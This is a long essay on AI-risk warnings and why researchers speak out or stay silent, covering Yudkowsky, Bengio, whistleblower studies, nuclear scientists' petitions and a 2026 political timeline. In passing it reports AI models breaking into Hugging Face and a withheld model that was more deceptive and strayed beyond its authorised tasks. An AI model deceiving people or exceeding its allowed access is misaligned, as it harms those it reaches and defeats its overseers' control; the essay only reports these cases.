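Several readers found the post crushing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish agreed with the strategy but thought the slogan would make people think of terminally ill patients ending their lives. Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, called her "outs", and plays as if she might draw one.

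This is more cheerful than Yudkowsky's slogan but encourages less caution, and commenters quickly noticed the danger. A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who decides that a reckless scheme is the only out left may wreck other outs she hasn't noticed.

Ladish also worried that Yudkowsky's pessimism could be self-fulfilling, because people who hear that every plan will fail may stop making plans. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation for this reason. One anecdote can't show how common that is, and Yudkowsky wrote the post partly to keep pessimists working. But the objection has some merit, since alignment research depends on people's willingness to try ideas that will probably fail.

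*Success without dignity* rejects the premise that our chances of survival are close to zero. It argues that luck could be enough to save us and that people who are sure of doom bear the burden of proof. If that is right, the advice to be honest and avoid wild schemes still holds, but people have no reason to give up hope of surviving.

Yudkowsky's forecast that nobody would listen has proved only partly correct, because the heads of several leading AI companies now endorse a slower pace. He and Soares have also addressed a much larger audience, including in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of advanced AI development, with governments prepared to attack rogue data centres if necessary. In an online discussion of this proposal, one commenter cited "Death with Dignity" as a reminder that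 enforcing a treaty by force doesn't justify individuals trying extreme schemes of their own.

MIRI now regards candour as a good default. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to say what they really believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice embarrassment and are more likely to dismiss a speaker who seems ashamed of her fears. He also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort about saying something unusual for evidence that it would be received badly. It is useful for a nervous researcher to check for this mistake, although speaking without embarrassment can also make a false claim sound sensible.

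### Whether a warner has to hope

A researcher can sincerely warn of a danger without hoping to prevent it, because a sincere warning requires only a belief that the danger is real. She can also keep warning people without that hope. McKinnon mentions someone who despairs of achieving an aim but still pursues it because she promised a loved one, now dead, that she would never give up. Albert Camus admired Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever, for carrying on with no hope of finishing.

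What she can't sincerely do without some hope is tell people that she is hopeful, or urge them to act because it might help.

But most pessimists have a little hope. Yudkowsky told his readers not to get their hopes up, but he still wanted humanity to survive, thought it barely possible, and treated that small chance as a reason to work. By Martin's definition, that is at least part of hoping. Yudkowsky mainly wanted people to give up the comforting feelings that often come with hope, because he thought they would make people deceive themselves. Someone like Bess may need those feelings to keep going, and she can have them honestly as long as she still says 1% when her family asks about her chances.

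## Why some researchers speak and others stay silent

Someone can accept an argument for warning the public and still not act on it for years. Yoshua Bengio understood why advanced AI might be dangerous long before he spoke out, and he has tried to work out what held him back.

### How Bengio came to feel the danger

Yoshua Bengio described his own silence in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. Around 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the arguments but didn't absorb what they meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way".

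When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed, and he eventually cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He began speaking publicly about the risks in March 2023. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

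A BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying so. He had been trying to describe how hard it is to question the work behind one's career and identity. He argues that most researchers want to think of themselves as good people doing something useful, so they dismiss the danger or settle for reassuring arguments. Bengio himself kept thinking about his grandchild, who was 20 months old. Some days he wished he could go back to how he felt before 2023.

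Guilt about what he had helped build could have led Bengio to speak, as could concern for particular people, such as his grandchild. He also writes that scientists must be able to accept that they were wrong, which suggests loyalty to the truth. Seeing himself as someone who does good kept him comfortable for years, but it gave him a reason to change course once he thought the work was dangerous. He had already won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, which makes a wish for recognition, the motive critics are most likely to suspect, less likely. He also writes more in his essay about how hard it is to admit a mistake in front of others than about recognition.

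His memories aren't enough to show which of these motives mattered most. ChatGPT was also new evidence, so perhaps he changed his mind mainly because the facts had changed, and the feelings came afterward.

Bengio doesn't claim to be free of bias. He thinks people who express certainty of doom are failing to keep an open mind, just like those who ridicule the danger as science fiction. He recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio concludes that scientists shouldn't make claims they can't support, but that decision-makers may need to act before anyone is sure. He told TIME that he can't bring the risks to zero, and perhaps nobody can, but that a tenfold cut in the probability of disaster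 would be worth doing.

### People who report wrongdoing

Bengio is one man, and an unusually eminent one. Psychologists have studied whistleblowers in much larger numbers, though mostly in settings far from AI.

People are bad at predicting whether they would speak up. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues asked students to help recruit others for an experiment that was plainly unethical, and gave them a chance to report it to a research committee. Only 9.4% reported it. When the researchers described the situation to a separate group, nearly two-thirds said they would have reported it.

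Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, suggest that people who see wrongdoing have to choose between fairness to everyone, which is a reason to report it, and loyalty to the people involved, which is a reason not to. They first asked 83 people how much they valued fairness compared with loyalty, and then how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to stabbing a shop owner to death, if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative.

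People who put fairness ahead of loyalty were somewhat more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. Ratings of fairness alone, or loyalty alone, did not reliably predict willingness to report.

In the next experiment, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Those who had argued for justice then rated their willingness to report at 4.98 out of 7 on average, against 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty. A repeat with 151 people gave 4.67 against 4.30. These differences are 0.47 and 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a few minutes of writing, but the participants may have felt some pressure to be consistent with their essays. The essays changed answers about friends and relatives much more than answers about strangers. This matters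 for AI researchers, who would often be condemning their friends' work.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to remember a time when they had or hadn't reported someone they knew. Those who had reported rated fairness 7.98 out of 10 as a reason and loyalty 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated loyalty 7.55 and fairness 4.51. But people may choose a flattering reason afterwards, such as saying they were loyal when they were scared.

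Finally, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers. They then saw some shoddy work, supposedly by another worker, and said whether he had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. Those who had written about fairness were harsher by 0.37 standard deviations. This study comes closest to real whistleblowing, but the workers risked nothing by complaining about a stranger.

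Loyalty can also be a reason to speak. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers also choose between loyalties, and that employees may find it easier to report when they think about the wider groups they belong to. A researcher could be loyal to her team, her company or humanity. If her company's stated purpose is to protect humanity, she may not feel that these loyalties conflict, which could make it easier for her to stay quiet.

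Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, studied people with more to lose. They used a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, 3,770 of whom had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Of those, 1,764 had told someone who could act on it and 1,312 had told nobody, so 57% of these two groups had reported what they saw. This figure excludes employees whose answers were missing or who had told only friends, colleagues or others unlikely to be able to act.

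The researchers then estimated how the odds of reporting changed with each one-point rise in an attitude, holding 13 others constant. For someone starting at the average of 57%, the changes would be roughly:

| Attitude | Odds multiplied by | New chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for other people and society | 1.32 | 64% |
| Understanding what the agencies that handle reports do | 1.16 | 61% |
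| Belief that the organisation is fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 57% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about the proof or seriousness | 0.83 | 53% |

Concern for others had the largest effect, though it was still modest. Fear of reprisal made people less likely to say they would report something in future, but it didn't predict whether they had reported in the past. Fear still seems to matter, because people who cared more about anonymity and protection from reprisal were less likely to have reported, and those concerns presumably reflect fear.

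The measure of loyalty has a similar problem, because it included worries about being seen as disloyal and about damaging relationships with colleagues, which someone could have without feeling any loyalty. The effect also weakened when Dungan and colleagues controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it wasted. Because people filled in the survey after deciding whether to report, some may have described themselves as public-spirited to fit what they had done.

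To deal with this last problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about their attitudes before mentioning whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether they said they would report wrongdoing. When the workers then guessed which of the 14 factors would matter most, they ranked these two ninth and eleventh, and put reprisals near the top.

Of the 1,764 federal whistleblowers, only 359 went to a union, the police, Congress, the press or another outside body. Moral concern didn't predict who would do so, but employees who thought their organisation was fair were more likely to report only internally. If the same holds at frontier AI companies, a researcher who thinks her company is fair may never warn the public, even if she has strong moral concerns.

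### Fear and futility

Researchers may stay silent about risks for the same ordinary reasons that other employees don't raise problems at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees who were studying business part-time. All but six had at some point felt unable to raise an important problem with their bosses. In explaining why, 30% said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and 22.5% feared losing a job, a promotion or something similar.

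So they worried at least as much about what people would think of them as about formal punishment. An AI researcher whose company tolerates dissent may still worry that colleagues will see her as hysterical. Strangers can be unkind too. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes a reply that accused Coxon of using the attention to offer "zero solutions".

Forty business students are a small sample, but large government surveys have also found that people doubt anyone will act. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (1992), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, reports that in a 1983 survey of US federal employees, 69% of those who knew of misconduct hadn't reported it. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that they thought nothing would be done. Fear of reprisal came second, at 37%.

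The 2010 survey that Dungan and colleagues used asked all respondents what would influence whether they reported wrongdoing if they saw it tomorrow. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports that 54% would give at least some weight to a belief that nothing *would* be done, and 41% to a belief that nothing *could* be done. The possibility of being suspended, demoted or fired would influence 37%. More respondents, 74%, would worry about whether they had enough proof. This worry must be worse for someone predicting what superintelligence will do, because she can't document harm that hasn't happened yet.

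But 97% also said it would matter to them if people's lives were in danger, while only 16% said the same of a cash award. If they meant it, the threat of extinction should make researchers unusually willing to speak. Bocchiaro's experiment with students gives us reason to doubt that people always do what they say they would.

Some researchers may stay silent because they feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers. Feeling powerless was a major reason people in these studies withheld concerns. A junior researcher may therefore feel that speaking up is pointless before she has considered whether it is.

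For *Contextualising Whistleblowing in State Institutions* (2022), Foxley interviewed former colleagues who had faced ethical problems in a British defence project with the Saudi Arabian National Guard. He traced their silence to fear, futility, complicity, choosing some other action, and reasoning about consequences. Davis thought complicity gives people a duty to speak, but it can also give them a reason not to, since a researcher who says that her company is endangering everyone has to explain why she worked there.

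Foxley argues that these causes form a loop that keeps an organisation silent. Suppose 50 employees each believe that nobody will listen. They all keep quiet, their managers hear no complaints and change nothing, and the employees take this as proof that they were right. Milliken and colleagues found some evidence of such shared silence. One woman at an internet consultancy recalled, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something, 26 thought colleagues also knew of the problem and felt unable to raise it.

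A few early speakers might break the loop, as in the threshold model, but they could also strengthen it. One of Milliken's interviewees decided not to raise a problem after hearing how the boss had dismissed a colleague who tried. A researcher who sees a warning get 100 million views and lead to nothing might also conclude that speaking is futile. If a legislator responds to the warning by holding a hearing, the researcher may instead decide that speaking is worthwhile.

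These studies are about people who kept something from their bosses. Many researchers at frontier companies do tell their bosses that they are afraid, and the bosses sometimes agree. These researchers are silent mainly in public, and they doubt governments and rival companies as much as their own managers. The loop could still work in much the same way, but some of their pessimism comes from the AI race and would remain even if every researcher spoke.

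### How much it hurts

Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but cannot do it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984 to describe nurses whose hospitals prevented them from acting on their moral judgment. For example, a nurse might have to keep giving a dying patient painful treatment because a doctor ordered it.

On a common scale of moral distress, healthcare workers rate how often they experience each of 27 situations and how distressing it is. When Elizabeth Epstein and colleagues published this version of the scale in 2019, they found that staff who were thinking of leaving their jobs had higher scores. So moral distress may push people to leave an institution, but not necessarily to speak about it.

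The scale would need changes before anyone could use it for AI. A catastrophe that hasn't happened would score 0 for frequency, however much a researcher dreaded it. It would be better to ask her about things she does, such as training a model she thinks her company can't control. The scale would also need to distinguish moral distress from ordinary fear of dying, which she could feel even if she had done everything right.

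Climate scientists offer a rough comparison. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 233 scientists who had worked on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 92 replied. About 60% said that worries about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. About 60% also expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, well above the limit that governments had agreed, and roughly two-thirds took part in climate advocacy. So at least a quarter of those who replied expected governments to miss the limit and campaigned anyway. But distressed scientists may have been more likely to reply, and *Nature* didn't ask about moral distress specifically.

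The only evidence about AI researchers is testimony. Marks's remark that many Anthropic staff desperately want to slow down sounds like moral distress, but it is one man's impression of his colleagues. Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov discuss their own feelings and those of people around them in an online dialogue. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist with several clients who work on AI safety.

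Meindertsma had thought about the risks for seven years without feeling scared. After seeing GPT-4, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. He compares this to grief after a terminal diagnosis and says he still sometimes has to hide from the subject to function. Ivanov had panic attacks when he first became worried. Some of his clients fear for their children, and others fear dying young or suffering forever. Some think their work is so important that they become too anxious to do it, which makes them more anxious.

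These accounts come from people who need a therapist, so they can't show how most AI researchers feel. Ivanov himself now finds AI safety work fun.

### Explaining away the other side

Sceptics sometimes attribute alarm about AI to group influence. Many people who worry about AI know each other, read the same websites and treat each other's fear as evidence. Before resigning, Coxon talked to Kokotajlo, who was already alarmed. But Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their conclusions weren't fully independent, since they had worked in the same field for decades and had just watched the same models improve, but neither simply adopted the other's fear. Groups can also spread calm. Bengio says that before 2023 he accepted his colleagues' common arguments for dismissing the risk.

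Another explanation is status. Someone who warns that her own field could end the world is also saying that her field is extremely important, and she may become famous for the warning, as Coxon did. This explanation fits less well for Hinton and Bengio, who were already famous, and for the 267 people whose names were hidden on the *Pacing the Frontier* list, who gained no fame.

Temperament probably plays some part. Ivanov calls himself a somewhat anxious person who is prone to care about danger. When illness kept him from working for a couple of months, he thought about AI risk much less. But Meindertsma suspects that the field mostly attracts people who can think about frightening possibilities without feeling bad. If he is right, many safety researchers are calmer than their beliefs would suggest, and anxiety can't be the main reason for those beliefs. Both men are judging only from people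 they know.

Money may explain why worried researchers stay silent better than it explains why others aren't worried. When alarmed people try to explain why others are calm, the most obvious reason is that researchers at frontier companies own shares that could lose value if governments slowed AI down. But Marks says that more senior employees are more concerned, and they presumably own more shares. Bengio was calm for years even though he stayed in academia and turned down industry salaries.

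By his own account, career and identity explain Bengio's case better. Denial is also real. Ivanov's mother told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong, and people often tell Meindertsma that they would rather not think about the subject too much. But the label "denial" is easy to use unfairly. Meindertsma treats the view that AI should replace humanity as a way of coping, although someone could hold it because of an argument, even a bad one. If we assume that every calm person is in denial, we can dismiss any evidence they offer against the danger. To their credit, Meindertsma and Ivanov admit that they are better at spotting the other side's delusions, and that sceptics would probably find plenty of delusions in people like them.

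None of these explanations settles whether the danger is real, because people can have bad motives for believing something true. But motives do affect how much we should infer from someone's worry alone.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger, then hears that a very anxious researcher is alarmed. If she thinks he would have a 90% chance of being alarmed if the danger were real and an 80% chance if it weren't, his alarm should raise her estimate only to about 11%. If he were calmer, with only a 30% chance of being alarmed when there was no danger, her estimate should rise to 25%. The same reasoning applies to people who are not alarmed. We learn almost nothing from an executive's reassurance if he would have given it regardless of the evidence.

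This gives some extra weight to the views of people like Bengio, whose conclusion was painful for him and reflected badly on his life's work. A safety researcher who warned about extinction for 20 years and then announced that she had been wrong would deserve similar attention. But motives matter much less once people give reasons that others can examine. For example, anyone investigating whether OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face can look at the computer logs and doesn't need to know why someone reported it.

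## What public warning does in safety work, and what it has changed

A public warning can make AI safer only by changing what people do, such as how they vote, which rules they write and what companies dare to release, whereas alignment researchers try to change the AI itself. A researcher who says that nobody will listen is making a political forecast, and scientists have issued enough warnings since 1945 to compare such forecasts with what happened.

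### What warnings are supposed to add

Even a perfect alignment method would protect nobody if companies didn't use it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but most American drivers didn't wear a belt until after states began to require it in the 1980s. If a safe way of training AI turned out to be slow or expensive, a company racing its competitors would be tempted to skip it. Legislators would find it easier to require the safe method if voters already understood the danger. Researchers may also need more time than that competition allows, and only companies and governments can give it to them.

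Warnings can also make it easier for people to say what they already think. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet because she expects voters to laugh, but once respected scientists have voiced the same fear, she can quote them. Researchers may also find it easier to speak after others have. Within two days of Coxon's thread, Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google, announced his resignation and told NBC News that "there is no one coming to save us", according to Mint.

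Companies may also change course to protect their reputations, since executives pay attention to lost customers. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a British poll in which almost one in four people said that warnings about the threat to humanity had made them use AI less or stop. The great majority had only cut down, and people are unreliable judges of why their habits change.

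### Why MIRI turned to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent many years on the mathematics of how a very capable AI could reason and still do what people want. In late 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and he saw an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI work as the best remaining hope.

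This was a strange choice for MIRI, whose co-founder had written two years earlier that humanity wouldn't even try very hard. But MIRI could make it without being optimistic about politics, as long as it thought politics had a better chance of working than research. The public and officials had taken talk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title forecasts what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence, so they want governments to agree that nobody may build it. To enforce this, they propose international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but no government has adopted the proposal.

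Their certainty is a drawback if they want a broad coalition. Someone who estimates the risk at 10% has good reason to support a treaty, but may stop reading the book because she thinks the title is false.

### The case for working quietly

Many safety researchers think they can do more good in a laboratory or a legislator's office than by campaigning in public. An expert on neural networks is often a mediocre campaigner. An adviser officials trust can fix a badly written clause in a bill, while a campaigner may only be able to say the bill is too weak. Public campaigns can also make an issue partisan, so that politicians on one side stop listening.

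California offers some support for this view. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio publicly backed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which the legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then asked a few academic experts for advice, and their report helped legislators write SB 53, a milder law that he signed in 2025. The report thus helped produce a law after public support from two of the field's most famous scientists had failed to do so. But Newsom might never have asked for the report without the fight over the first bill. SB 53 is also limited, since it mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents and doesn't let the state stop a dangerous model.

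Congress had a similar head start in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June, three months before Coxon resigned. When alarmed legislators wanted something to vote for in September, they already had a draft to work from.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments tend to adopt new policies when a problem has their attention, someone has a worked-out solution, and politicians are willing to act, all at the same time. If he is right, new safety rules usually depend on both warnings and quiet work. A researcher who is good at drafting rules should probably draft them, but the people who could pass her draft may ignore it until someone frightens them about the problem.

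### The nuclear scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report urging the United States to demonstrate the atomic bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before considering using it against Japan. They predicted that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race. Days later, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

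In July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed terms of surrender and refused them. General Groves held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Both appeals failed immediately, and they show how little private dissent achieved in wartime. Because both were secret, we can learn almost nothing from them about what happens when scientists warn the public, though people sometimes cite them as proof that governments ignore scientists.

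The same scientists did better when they could speak openly. In late 1945 they campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and the following year Congress gave control to a civilian commission. They were among the bill's most active opponents.

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, including Rotblat, published a manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. They asked governments to renounce war and invited scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Governments did not renounce war, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew for another three decades. But scientists from both sides met in 1957 at the first Pugwash conference.

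Pugwash's contribution to later treaties is disputed. The clearest case is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Negotiations had stalled over how to detect secret tests. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations that would record tremors, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea. Negotiators still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so they settled for a partial ban that needed none.

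Khrushchev and President Kennedy had other reasons to sign. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and parents in many countries worried about radioactive fallout in milk. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which uses Soviet records, argues that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet policy, including on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Historians who emphasise the interests of the two governments give the scientists less credit. It seems most likely that the scientists helped leaders who already wanted a treaty to find one they could accept.

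An accident also helped the manifesto find an audience. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing crew with fallout, so Russell was warning people about a danger they had just read about in the newspapers.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. They asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading company paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that July.

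Two months after the letter, Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement was so general that no signer could violate it, which is probably why the heads of rival companies could sign it. Goudarzi (2023) asked why they kept improving a technology they feared so much, since AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami.

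The extinction statement still had more visible effects than the pause letter. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it that October in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute. Days later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak's use of the quotation is very direct evidence of influence. But in April, before the statement came out, his government had already announced the taskforce that grew into the institute, so the signatories probably strengthened an existing plan. The institute now tests frontier companies' models before and after release.

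In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. No government has imposed such a ban, but less than a year after the appeal, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States. The appeal may have made the idea more respectable, but by then Sanders and Casar had many other reasons to act.

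### What followed Coxon's thread

The reaction to Coxon's resignation surprised him, according to the Hindustan Times. The next day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Altman agreed within hours, followed by Hassabis and Musk.

The people with the most power to impose a slowdown were unmoved. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a day later Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

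Coxon's request to Congress was milder than his thread. He told NBC News that legislators should work out a long-term framework and let the companies regulate themselves in the meantime, because he believed the companies' leaders really wanted to slow down. He thought a law requiring a "kill switch" would soon be out of date.

On 29 September he got something like the first half of this. At the White House, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to have controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that day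 he had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The four measures may make companies more careful, but none requires them to develop AI more slowly.

New York City went further in that it could compel companies to answer questions. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people to the city council's hearing on 5 October after the council speaker's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. The council was considering bills to give whistleblowers a share of fines, to let people sue developers for some harms, and to require outside checks on some systems before anyone deploys them in the city. Coxon was clearly invited because of his thread. But a city council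 has little control over what companies train in California, so the hearing mattered more as publicity than as a way to slow the race.

### How much anyone slowed down

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because internal tests found that the model didn't meet safety standards (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is the clearest example of restraint since Coxon resigned. The test results were reason enough for the decision, though national attention may have led OpenAI to apply its standards more strictly.

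The restraint didn't last long. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This may be true, but nobody outside the company can see what it would have released otherwise. Coxon and Hubinger, however, mainly fear AI improving itself inside the companies. A company that delays a release can still use the model for its own research, so even a long delay might do little to reduce that danger.

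Anthropic's release came on 9 November, the same day it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with OpenAI, Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Without the two leading countries in AI, the Paris Call can't give a company much assurance that its rivals will stop if it does.

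### The bills in Congress

Coxon's thread was only one reason for the politicians' alarm. Several of the main bills came after that summer's break-ins by AI models but before the thread, as the dates in WLRN's list and in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) help to show:

| Bill | When its sponsors made it public | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
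| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, introduced in July | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists |
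| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Have a federal agency write standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | By 12 September | Let regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk |

Even the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, which came out the day after the thread, said they were responding to the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon is more likely to have influenced the last bill. Senator Ted Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the thread, and Hubinger's quick confirmation of it, with getting him to join the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on the bill. But WLRN describes the bill as a revived one, so Coxon at most helped revive it.

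A later change to the FRONTIER Act may also reflect the warnings. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was rewriting it to make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Hubinger said recursive self-improvement was what worried him, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had raised it too, so any credit belongs more to insiders generally than to Coxon.

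None of these bills had become law by 4 December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that legislators still lacked a clear consensus on what a final law should contain. They hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Any bill Congress hasn't passed will lapse in January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

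They will then face a friendlier Congress. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. But Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would be harder than convincing the public. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters of a strict law might need around 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

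### The warning or the incidents

In mid-September, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for urgent legislation. Their letter cited the Hugging Face attack as a turning point. Representative Don Beyer, who led the group, also mentioned "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" when he announced the letter.

Comparing three periods gives a little evidence of what public warning changes. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he gave a very similar warning with no such incident to point to, and Congress did nothing. In July and August 2026 there were incidents but no widely read warning, and the result was some bills and a staff petition. In September there were both, and the heads of four rival companies called for a slower pace within a week.

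This suggests that the incidents made people ready to believe a warning, and that Coxon's thread made them talk about it all at once. But AI was also far more capable than in 2024, voters were angry about data centres, and an election was two months away. Company leaders were also already considering a slowdown. The National reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the day before Coxon's thread that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Coxon can't have given them the idea, though his thread may well have determined when they said it in public.

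### What the polls show

Most Americans wanted slower AI development years before they had heard of Coxon. In August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The questions differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that support for slowing AI fell, but it gives no sign of a surge either.

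General unease follows the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% in June 2026. The jump came in the year ChatGPT spread and the first two open letters appeared, so we can't tell from the polls which of these caused it.

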